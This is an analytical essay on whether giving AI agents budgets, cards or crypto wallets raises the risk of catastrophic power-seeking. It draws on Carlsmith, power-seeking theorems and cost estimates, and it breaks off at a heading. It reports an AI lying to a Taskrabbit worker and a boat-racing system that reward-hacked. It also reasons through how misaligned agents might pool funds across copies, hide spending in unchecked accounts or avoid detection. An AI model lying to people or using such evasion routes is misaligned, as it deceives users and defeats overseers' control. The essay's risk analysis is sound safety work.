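# Does Giving AI Agents Money Materially Raise the Risk of Catastrophic Power-Seeking?

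## What it means to give an AI agent money, and what is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. For example, a chatbot can list flights to Lisbon, while an agent can also compare the fares, fill in the passenger form and pay. The ability to pay is newer than the rest. Agents can now hold budgets, use payment cards and bank logins, and control cryptocurrency wallets, and large companies sell some of these abilities to consumers.

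Most worries about giving an AI agent money are familiar ones, such as fraud, mistaken orders or a drained account. A larger worry is that money might help an agent with unintended goals gain power over people and, in the worst case, permanently take power away from humanity. People who take that possibility seriously still disagree about whether money adds much to the risk.

### Misalignment, power-seeking and catastrophe

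*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines the terms needed for this dispute. An AI system behaves in a misaligned way when it does something its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives, rather than because of incompetence. A trading system that misjudges a share price while trying to make money, as intended, is not misaligned. Carlsmith says misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

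Power-seeking here means trying to gain or keep control over resources, people or institutions in ways the designers did not intend. Misaligned behaviour can do harm without being power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain more control. It would be power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to plan the electricity supply better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Catastrophe here means the permanent loss of control over the future by nearly all humans. An agent's theft of ten million dollars would be serious, but it would not be a catastrophe by this definition.

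Carlsmith's argument for expecting such a catastrophe has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070, (1) it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; (2) people will have strong incentives to build and use these systems; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways, together doing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In 2021, Carlsmith combined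 rough probabilities for these premises into an overall probability of about 5%, which he called highly unstable. A year later, he raised it to more than 10%.

None of the six premises concerns an agent's access to money. Money is first on Carlsmith's list of resources that a planning system could be expected to want because they help with so many different goals. It also comes up in his discussion of safety. Designers can try to give a system the right objectives, but they can also limit its capabilities and control its circumstances, meaning its options and incentives. Human society constantly relies on controlling people's circumstances. Carlsmith's example is a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob's employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on law and reputation to deter theft, all without needing to reform his character.

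So letting an agent spend money is a safety decision even if the agent itself doesn't change. But Carlsmith adds that Bob's capabilities also matter, a point that anticipates much of the later disagreement. If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account without his employer noticing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the threat of punishment would deter him less.

### Five kinds of access

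"Giving an agent money" covers arrangements that leave the agent with very different amounts of freedom. In the most restrictive, a person approves every purchase. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works this way. Meta said in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent checks with its user before buying anything and cannot see the user's payment details. According to Stripe, the payments company that handles the checkout, the user approves the total in the chat. If the business is one of the million or more that accept Stripe's Link wallet, Muse then pays with a method the user has saved there. Otherwise, Link issues a virtual card that works once, for that purchase.

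OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, gained a similar arrangement in November. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that every purchase requires a security check. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, then confirms with something like a fingerprint or a face scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. An agent on these terms can propose a purchase but has no money in the ordinary sense. The safeguard works only if the user reviews each purchase attentively, and Meta's executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

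With a capped card, the user sets a limit once and the agent spends within it without asking again. Visa and OpenAI announced plans of this sort in June 2026. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes spending caps, restrictions on which merchants an agent can pay, and rules about when it must seek approval. The two companies also mentioned coding agents that would buy their own computing power, a purchase more relevant to this dispute than groceries because AI systems run on computing power. For ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI plans rules on amounts, product categories and time periods so that users can delegate routine purchases, but Hindustan Times noted that the first release did not include them.

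An agent with standing access to an account can log in as the user. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from services such as 1Password. Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them. If the website is a bank, or a shop with a card on file, the agent can use the login to spend the user's money. A card network's cap may then have no effect, leaving spending limited only by the account balance and the maker's rules on when the agent must stop and ask. Makers adjust those rules. *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a December statement from OpenAI that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, while still checking before important actions.

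In the cases so far, the agent has only spending authority over someone else's money, and the owner can revoke it. This changes when the agent alone controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Such a wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever holds the key can send the funds. If the agent holds the only copy, its user can't cancel a card or call the bank, and may have no remedy short of getting into the computer where the key is stored.

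Legal ownership goes further in one respect, because the law would treat the money as the agent's own and protect it against people who wanted it back, including the agent's maker. But an owner may not control the money. A child may own a trust fund and be unable to spend any of it. Similarly, an agent could in principle own money under a guardian's supervision, while another agent with no legal standing moved funds freely from a wallet. The ordering by freedom is therefore only rough at the top. The payment features that Meta and OpenAI have announced are in the lower part of the range.

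All five are forms of granted money, which people knowingly let an agent spend or own. Acquired money is what an agent gets for itself by earning, persuading, borrowing or stealing. The dispute is largely about how much granted money matters when an agent can acquire its own.

### The two positions

The argument that money materially raises the risk starts from the effort it saves an agent. Carlsmith observes that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it to them, but nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent seeks power may likewise depend on how easily it can do so. An agent with funds can buy computing power, services and human labour without needing a separate plan to obtain each. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with a case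 from 2023 in which an AI system that could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that websites use to block bots, hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve it. Approved funds also make an agent's early purchases harder to notice, because they sit among thousands of legitimate ones, whereas an agent that must steal its first thousand dollars risks exposure when it is weakest. The amounts agents control may also grow over time. A user who has approved a hundred sensible purchases has a reason to stop checking, and a company whose customers stop checking has a reason to offer higher limits. By the time anyone sees a problem, businesses may depend on agents that hold large sums.

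The opposing argument is that giving an agent money makes little difference to the risk, whether or not the agent is capable enough to threaten humanity. If it isn't, a few hundred dollars won't make it so, since many people have that much and very few of them are a threat to humanity. If it is, it can outdo the best humans at persuasion, hacking or business, and so can get money itself. 80,000 Hours, which regards the danger as among the world's most pressing problems, lists earning money among the things that a large population of AI systems could do on the way to disempowering people. The Taskrabbit case also fits this argument, since the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot and the system overcame his suspicion by lying about having poor eyesight. On this view, withholding a payment card from such an agent is like keeping the bank account from Bob when he can already hack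 into it. The restriction inconveniences users every day and fails in exactly the cases that matter. It may even do harm, if an agent with a legitimate way to get what it wants would have less reason to use an illegitimate one.

The dilemma is a good argument about agents that could do nothing dangerous with money and agents that could raise any sum unaided. But it passes too quickly over the agents in between, which could use money well but could not obtain it without a serious chance of getting caught. For these agents, a grant might matter a great deal. How wide this middle range is and how long AI systems spend in it are empirical questions, and someone who thinks the range is narrow can accept nearly everything in the first argument and still conclude that budgets hardly matter. The size of the grant also matters, since the argument from small budgets hardly applies to a company that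 gives an agent control of its treasury.

### A measure of the added risk

Both sides are making claims about marginal risk, which is the risk with a particular grant of money minus the risk without it. Arguments that AI is dangerous in general or that money is useful don't settle how large this difference is.

Take one agent over a fixed period. Let *s* be the chance that it seeks power, and let *c* be the chance that, if it does, the attempt ends in catastrophe. The risk is then *s* × *c*. Writing *s*₀ and *c*₀ for the values without the money and *s*₁ and *c*₁ for the values with it, the marginal risk is

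*s*₁*c*₁ − *s*₀*c*₀

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and estimate nothing.

| Case | *s* | *c* | Risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | 10% | 1% | 0.100% | |
| Money raises *c* only | 10% | 1.1% | 0.110% | +0.010 points |
| Money raises *c* and lowers *s* | 8% | 1.1% | 0.088% | −0.012 points |

In the second row, money makes a power-seeking agent a tenth more likely to succeed, so the risk rises by a tenth. In the third row, money has the same effect but also gives the agent a reason to cooperate, and the total risk falls below where it started. The grant reduces total risk only if it brings *s*₁ below the break-even value of *s*₀*c*₀/*c*₁, which is about 9.1% here. Because the net change in risk depends on both effects, showing that money would be useful to a hostile agent is not enough to show that granting it increases total risk.

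People who think budgets matter expect *c*₁ to be well above *c*₀. They may also expect *s* to rise, since an agent that would pass up a difficult opportunity can be tempted by an easy one. People who think budgets are negligible expect *c*₁ and *c*₀ to be nearly equal. A third possible view is that some grants of money are a safety measure because they lower *s*.

The two quantities are not independent, however, so changing one in the formula while holding the other fixed can mislead. Suppose that, in the example, two of the ten percentage points of power-seeking come from agents with no real chance of success, so the other eight account for the whole 0.100% risk. If money dissuades only the agents that would have failed anyway, *s* falls to 8%, but the average chance of success among the remaining power-seekers is now 1.25%, and the risk is still 0.100%. A fall in *s* is reassuring only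 if some of the dissuaded agents might have succeeded.

Carlsmith's own figures can't go directly into the formula. His fourth premise resembles *s* and his fifth resembles *c*, but he was estimating what all the world's AI systems might do by 2070, under whatever financial arrangements people happened to make. The total risk can be high even if each payment card adds almost nothing to it.

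## The argument that money is useful for almost any goal

Very different goals often call for the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win a yacht race would both do better with more money. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that something similar would hold for AI systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of the idea in 2012, calling it instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals it has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive improvement, better technology and more resources.

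Bostrom also holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything, from medical cures to paperclips. If he is right on both points, money would raise *c*, the chance that an attempt at power succeeds, for almost any goal such a system might have, and people could predict this without knowing the goal.

Carlsmith lists money first among resources. He treats convergence as an empirical claim. If controlling such things would in fact help an agent, and the agent plans well enough to see this, its plans should reflect it. He gives a modest example from existing systems, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of the objects. At one stage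 the hiders locked a ramp in their own room before the seekers could reach it. So a system can learn to secure resources without being directly rewarded for it. But Carlsmith notes that nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour, whereas the makers of a payment agent presumably would.

### What is special about money

Most resources suit only some purposes. A server can run software and a contractor can sign for a parcel, but neither can replace the other. Money can pay for both, and it can also buy influence through advertising and donations.

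An agent can also save money before it knows what it will need. This helps with any plan that might go wrong, because the same reserve can replace a server that someone has switched off or a contractor who has quit. The agent can also transfer money to another agent or a person much more easily than it can transfer a reputation. If it has already sent the money elsewhere, shutting the agent down won't necessarily stop the spending.

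Money's usefulness depends on other people's cooperation, since it buys only what someone will sell and a bank can freeze an account. It also depends on the form of access. An agent can buy fewer things with a capped card that works only at approved shops than with a cryptocurrency wallet, and it can't easily save the card's unspent limit or pass it on. Agents with the most restricted access therefore lack some of what makes money useful for almost any goal.

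### Four claims that need separate support

"Money is useful for almost any goal, so AI agents will seek it" can mean any of four things:

1. Money would help with most goals.
2. A capable agent will therefore want money, in the sense that its plans will favour getting it.
3. The agent will pursue money against its designers' intentions.
4. The agent will get enough money to matter.

Bostrom infers in a single sentence that agents are likely to pursue what is useful to them. Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*) and the philosopher David Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) both object to this inference.

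The claim that money is useful needs the least support, because it requires only that things for sale would help with most goals. It still depends on what it means for money to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two existing accounts, one of them based on probability, and argues that neither supports the more frightening versions of the thesis. But few people on either side of the dispute about budgets doubt that money is useful in the everyday sense.

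Whether an agent seeks money also depends on what it must give up to get it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has little reason to collect resources, because any time it spent getting rich would delay the milk.

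An agent will pursue money against its designers' intentions only if it also cares too little about what the pursuit would damage. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent might have similar values, or might give great weight to its instructions. The usefulness of money is no evidence that an agent lacks such restraints, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the difficulty of specifying what a system should aim at. Carlsmith mentions a system that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. He adds that once an agent is planning towards a flawed objective and can see that power would help, it will stay harmless only if its planning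 consistently ignores this. He thinks training might achieve that, but he expects it to be delicate.

If an agent is given money, this step no longer requires it to take money from anyone, so it can go wrong only in how it keeps or spends what it was given. An agent with moderate scruples might misuse that money even if it wouldn't steal outright, just as many employees who would never rob a bank have padded an expense claim.

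Getting enough money to matter is harder still. The agent must want a great deal of it, overcome any opposition, and be able to buy things that confer real power. Thorstad focuses on the first condition, observing that most people pursue some money but very few pursue control over humanity, partly because they find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states, which may seek power without trying to obliterate every competitor because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI agent could likewise want a larger budget without wanting control over humanity.

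### How easy access changes behaviour

Carlsmith contrasts the billion-dollar company with the billion-dollar cheque to answer people who doubt that intelligent agents seek power, since most humans don't seem to. He argues that human restraint depends partly on circumstances. Most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them, the law constrains them, and great wealth takes enormous effort to get. The cheque offers the same person the same money for far less effort.

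A rough calculation shows how this could work for an AI agent. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that renting an extra server without permission is worth 5 points to an agent, on its own scale of value, and that getting caught would cost it 100. If it has to steal the rent, the effort costs it 1 point and there is a 10% chance that someone catches it. The expected value is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −6.5

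and the agent leaves the idea alone. Now give it a payment card. The effort falls to 0.1 and the chance of getting caught falls to 1%, because the rent looks like any other bill:

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 − 0.1 = 3.85

The agent rents the server, although its goals have not changed. The card has raised *s* in the earlier formula. But suppose the agent also subtracts 10 points for breaking its instructions, whether or not anyone finds out. Then it declines with or without the card.

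People sometimes tell Gallow that a superintelligent agent will seek resources because the costs to it will be so low. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so any claim about an agent's costs is also a claim about its desires, which nobody knows in advance. This is a fair objection to predictions about agents in general, but it is weaker when applied to a grant of money, which reduces the work and the chance of failure for agents with many different desires.

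The cheque is still an imperfect comparison. Crossing the street to collect it breaks no rule, and the person who does so may spend the money on a house. The comparison also depends on the cheque being for a billion dollars, since few people would risk crossing a motorway for a five-dollar note.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions like these with proofs. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which represents the world as a set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state carries a reward. These rewards represent the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

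In this model, a state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different goals. For a state *s* (here a place in the model, not the probability above), the definition is

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R* is the reward at *s* itself, and the average runs over possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Subtracting *R* excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

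For example, an agent might be finishing a project with part of its budget unspent. It can return the money, which leads to one end state, or keep it and then choose among three others. The agent cares only about which end state it reaches.

| First move | End states still reachable | Rankings that favour the move |
|---|---|---|
| Return the money | Project closed | 6 of 24 |
| Keep the money | More computing power; hired help; savings | 18 of 24 |

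Four end states can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. "Project closed" comes first in six of them, and one of the other three comes first in the remaining 18, so keeping the money is the best move for three-quarters of the rankings. If each end state gets a random value between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 0.75, while "Project closed" averages 0.5. These averages are also the two positions' power scores under the definition above.

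Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Roughly, suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, once the states are relabelled. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many permutations of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They mainly apply this result to shutdown, which many such models represent as a single state the agent cannot leave. In those models, most goals favour avoiding shutdown. They use "money is power" to illustrate their definition of power, but the proofs do not involve money. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, which is their closest claim to the dispute about budgets.

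*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes in detail an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent decides how much to spend in each one. Spending can produce new resources, and whatever the agent doesn't spend carries over. This is quite close to how an investor handles money. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to do so whenever the resources would serve its goals better elsewhere. But this result has little bearing on an agent that cares what happens to the people in the region.

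### What the theorems leave open

The fact that 18 of the 24 rankings favour keeping the money doesn't mean a real agent has a 75% chance of keeping it. The other six include the rankings of an agent that most wants to hand back unspent funds when the project ends, which is the kind of agent developers would be trying to produce. Thorstad illustrates the point with an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives values that favour robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reshuffled values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

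How reassuring this is depends on how well training works. Thorstad accepts that training is imperfect but thinks it can rule out catastrophic goals without being anywhere near perfect. To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a budget and a long task. Carlsmith drew this distinction in 2021, when he wrote that he expected advanced systems to understand what people want but thought the hard part would be getting them to pursue it.

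Counting end states at all is also a problem. In the budget example, "hired help" could be one end state or fifty, depending on whether it matters who gets hired. Thorstad uses this in a case he calls Dreamland, where he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. By the theorem's logic, most goals now favour going to Dreamland and staying there. Likewise, if returning the money in the budget example led to a choice among 97 harmless pastimes, 97% of rankings would favour returning it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see the pastimes as much the same and value them similarly. That seems to me to describe intelligent behaviour only if the agent's values explain what it does, and then the number of options no longer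 predicts much.

Gallow uses a different model, in which an agent's desires are random and may concern how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. He finds that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. In the budget example, the agent is as likely to prefer "return the money" to "keep the money and hire help" as the reverse. It is more likely to keep the money overall only because three of the four plans begin that way. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, but he distinguishes this from a bias towards resources. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. On his assumptions, the agent is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans start with playing. By the same reasoning, an agent might gamble with its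 budget when it could have banked it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics and defends part of the original idea. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a new position adds lotteries and removes none, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the new position extends the old set in every direction, every agent that maximises expected value and has any preferences at all will choose it, and will give up a little or take a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might have this effect, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities. An unconditional grant comes closer to the ideal than most ways of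 getting money, because the agent can leave it unspent, whereas starting a company takes time and involves risk.

Tarsney also proves that his own approach has a limit: no complete ranking of positions by power can predict an agent's choices without some knowledge of its goals. His proof is easy to restate in terms of money. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can have one of two grants. One pays for insurance, which lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other pays for promotion, which lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the insurance, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas promotion would satisfy it five times in six. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should take the promotion,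 which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. In a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources, Tarsney thinks that knowing power is useful for most goals may help relatively little in predicting what agents will do. An agent with a shopping budget is in this second situation.

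### What follows for a small grant

Suppose a user gives an agent a card with a $200 limit and nothing else changes. A misaligned agent that plans well can still do everything it could do before, because it can ignore the card, and it can now do a few more things. Its chance of success, *c*, should therefore not fall, and it may rise. None of the critics' objections applies to this modest conclusion. The conclusion might not hold if the card came with closer monitoring, because the spending records could expose the agent's plan. The argument also doesn't establish whether *s* rises or falls.

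The argument doesn't establish how far *c* would rise. In the budget example, keeping the money is the better choice under 18 of the 24 rankings whether the budget is five dollars or five billion, as long as it makes the same three end states available. The amount matters only because it affects what the agent can buy, which the theorems don't address. Tarsney makes almost no quantitative claims, and says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing.

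Fungibility makes money useful for many plans, but it also makes any particular sum replaceable, which supports sceptics who doubt that an agent's budget matters much. If an agent could earn another $200 by the end of the afternoon, withholding the card would only delay it until then.

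## Estimates of how much a budget adds: its size, the number of agents and the terms of the account

The argument that small budgets add negligible risk depends partly on prices. If $200 buys nothing that would help an agent take power, giving the agent $200 hardly matters. So it helps to know what different sums would buy, starting with computing power, running time on a leading AI model and human work.

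### What the money buys

The chip prices below are for Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor that companies rent by the hour. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The price of running a model comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. According to the paper, 1.2 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) is about 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for their best models, which implies a price of roughly $12 per million. At that price, the paper's example AI, which produces 100 tokens a second, would cost about $104 a day to run. The table uses an assumed freelance rate of $25 an hour because actual rates vary so much.

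| Budget | H100 rental | Output from a leading model | Freelance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 36.5 hours | 8 million tokens (1 day) | 4 hours |
| $10,000 | 3,650 hours | 830 million tokens (3 months) | 400 hours |
| $1 million | 365,000 hours | 83 billion tokens (26 years) | 40,000 hours |
| $1 billion | 365 million hours | 83 trillion tokens (26,000 years) | 40 million hours |

The chip figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Advertised H100 prices that week had a median of $3.53, and the cloud company Nebius raised its own price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump*. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported that this was the company's second increase in three months. Prices for newer chips have been more volatile.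 Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported at one point that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Sometimes a buyer with money can't get chips at all. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

Even so, $100 buys very little at any of these prices. The larger sums are harder to judge. Millions of people have $1 million and are no threat to humanity, which seems to support the sceptics even for sums well beyond a shopping budget. But people can't buy copies of themselves, whereas an agent with $1 million could keep 26 copies of a leading AI working day and night for a year. It would still depend on a company to sell it the computing time, and the copies might not share its goals.

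### Compared with a training run or a data centre

Sceptics can also point to the cost of large AI projects. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. It also estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

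A training run would cost $190 million at the rental price above, assuming it takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the chips average 40% of their peak speed. Alpha One Index's *AI Infrastructure Index* lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. The estimate excludes staff, data and the experiments before the final run.

| Budget | Share of the assumed training run | Share of a one-gigawatt data centre | Anthropic's computing bill for |
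|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.00005% | 0.0000003% | 0.08 seconds |
| $10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00003% | 8 seconds |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 0.003% | 13 minutes |
| $1 billion | 5 complete runs | 2.6% | 9 days |

A chip factory is also too expensive. If one costs $20 billion, a round number assumed for comparison, even $1 billion covers only a twentieth of the cost.

These figures are strong evidence against the scenario in which an agent saves its allowance until it can buy its way to power. They are much weaker evidence against one in which an agent needs to buy only what it can't get in other ways. Such an agent may need only one small purchase, and the value of what it could gain doesn't show how much that purchase would help. For example, an agent that could steal computing power might need money only to pay somebody for a few hours of work.

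### Generals and wine

The best argument that a budget adds negligible risk comes from *Risk-Averse AIs*, and it doesn't depend on prices. The paper proposes that developers pay AI systems wages, which could be as low as ten cents a day, so that misaligned systems have something to lose by rebelling. It answers the objection that a hostile AI could spend its wages on the rebellion by arguing that AI systems capable of rebelling will probably have powerful positions anyway, running companies, advising world leaders and doing much of the world's work. Paying them would be like a dictator giving expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly improves their chances in a coup, though it may make them less keen to attempt one.

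The wine barely changes *c*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The same reasoning applies to budgets as well as wages. If an AI already directs $1 billion of a company's spending, giving it a $100 card increases the money at its disposal by one part in ten million.

But the comparison with generals applies only to an AI that already holds a position of authority. An agent that books flights and orders groceries has no such position, and $100 may be nearly all the money it can use. Such an agent will often be too weak to be dangerous, but the middle range of agents described earlier may include some with considerable ability and very little authority, such as a skilled coding agent that its developers confine to a closed test system.

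The reply also assumes that money gives the AI no freedom that its position lacks. This is more plausible in the general's case because his gift is wine rather than cash. A general commands thousands of soldiers, but only through officers, who would question an order to send tanks to the palace. With a little private cash, he could hire a printer and a driver who have never met those officers. Similarly, an AI running a company might direct millions of dollars, but through invoices that other people can read. For some purposes, a small account that nobody checked would be more useful to it than another million in the company's budget.

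The paper doesn't propose an account like that. It proposes payments flexible enough to serve whatever goals an AI has, but says too much flexibility could be dangerous and recommends that people vet what the AI asks for. It also predicts that developers will shut down AIs that spend their money suspiciously. On those terms, the payment is much more like a specific good, such as wine, than like cash.

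The amount can't be ignored entirely, though. The minimum of ten cents a day buys the paper's example AI less than a minute and a half of its own running time. But the paper suggests that developers could pay thousands of times more than the minimum, to allow for errors in its assumptions. A thousand times the minimum is $100 a day, which would almost pay to run a second copy around the clock.

### Ten million small accounts

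Ten million agents with $100 each have $1 billion between them. That many agents is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million leading-model agents at once. A company that issues ten million payment cards to agents is making a single decision, so the small amount on each card doesn't show that the decision is safe.

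Whether the agents could use the billion as a single sum depends partly on what they care about. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes two extremes for copies of the same model. With equal caring, a copy values $5 going to another copy as much as $5 going to itself. With zero caring, it places no value on money that goes to other copies, so it has no reason to pool its budget. Copies that care equally do have a reason to pool, but they also need a common plan, somewhere to send the money and a time to start. They might settle on these without exchanging messages, because copies of the same model tend to reason in the same way from the same information. But agents working for ten million different users have different information, and any channel they used to share it would be another thing people could detect.

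Keeping the plan secret would also be difficult. Suppose each $100 payment independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading someone to uncover the whole scheme. Then the chance that nobody uncovers it is 0.99999 raised to the power of the number of payments.

| Accounts taking part | Money pooled | Chance that nobody uncovers it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 90% |
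| 1 million | $100 million | 0.005% |
| 10 million | $1 billion | effectively zero |

The 1 in 100,000 figure is made up, and a different one would change the point at which secrecy fails. But the pattern suggests that copies are a more plausible route to $1 million than to $1 billion. Real payments also wouldn't be independent. Ten million transfers to the same stranger would look odd to a payment company even if no user complained, and investigators who caught one copy would have good reason to suspect the others. The developer could then withdraw the model everywhere, which would also stop the copies that hadn't been caught.

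Copies of an agent could have a combined effect without pooling their money. Ten million shopping agents that each spend $100 a month direct $12 billion a year. If they all slightly favoured one supplier, no user would lose enough to notice, and users might approve every purchase. This would help a misaligned agent only if it controlled the supplier or had some bargain with it. But spending caps on each account wouldn't prevent it, and someone would have to look at the agents' combined spending to detect it.

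### Growing a small sum

An agent could also invest its budget. Turning $100 into $1 million requires a little over 13 doublings. That takes 97 years at a return of 10% a year, eight years at 10% a month, and about two and a half years at 1% a day.

Of these rates, only 1% a day seems fast enough to worry about, and an agent that could earn that for years would have little trouble finding its first $100. Few strategies would keep working that long anyway, because the agent's trades would start to move prices as its account grew from $100 to $1 million. So compounding makes a small grant important mainly for an agent that invests extremely well but can't raise a small stake. That combination is odd, though it might describe an agent that people keep away from every other source of money.

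Many forms of access to money don't let an agent compound its gains. A capped card has no balance to invest, and if an agent trades from its user's account, the profits belong to the user. To compound gains, an agent needs money it can keep, either because it owns the money or because it controls a wallet.

*Risk-Averse AIs* offers a further reassurance about the systems it recommends, which is that they would be extremely reluctant to hold risky investments. Its authors want developers to aim for AIs that value wealth *w* according to the formula

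*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*)

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. Their main example has α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars. It follows that the AI will accept a bet to win or lose *x* dollars only if its chance of winning is above 1/(1 + *e*^(−α*x*)). That comes to 52.5% for a $10 bet, 73% for $100 and 99.995% for $1,000. The thresholds are the same however rich the AI already is, so it never starts to make larger bets as its wealth grows, and its gains can't snowball.

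This is convincing for the main example. But the paper also considers an AI with α = 0.000001, and argues that developers could still afford to pay it not to rebel. That AI would bet $100,000 with a 52.5% chance of winning, the same chance the first AI requires to bet $10. It could grow quite rich before its caution made much difference. Both results also depend on training having worked, and an agent with an ordinary appetite for risk offers no such protection.

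### Paying for its own hosting

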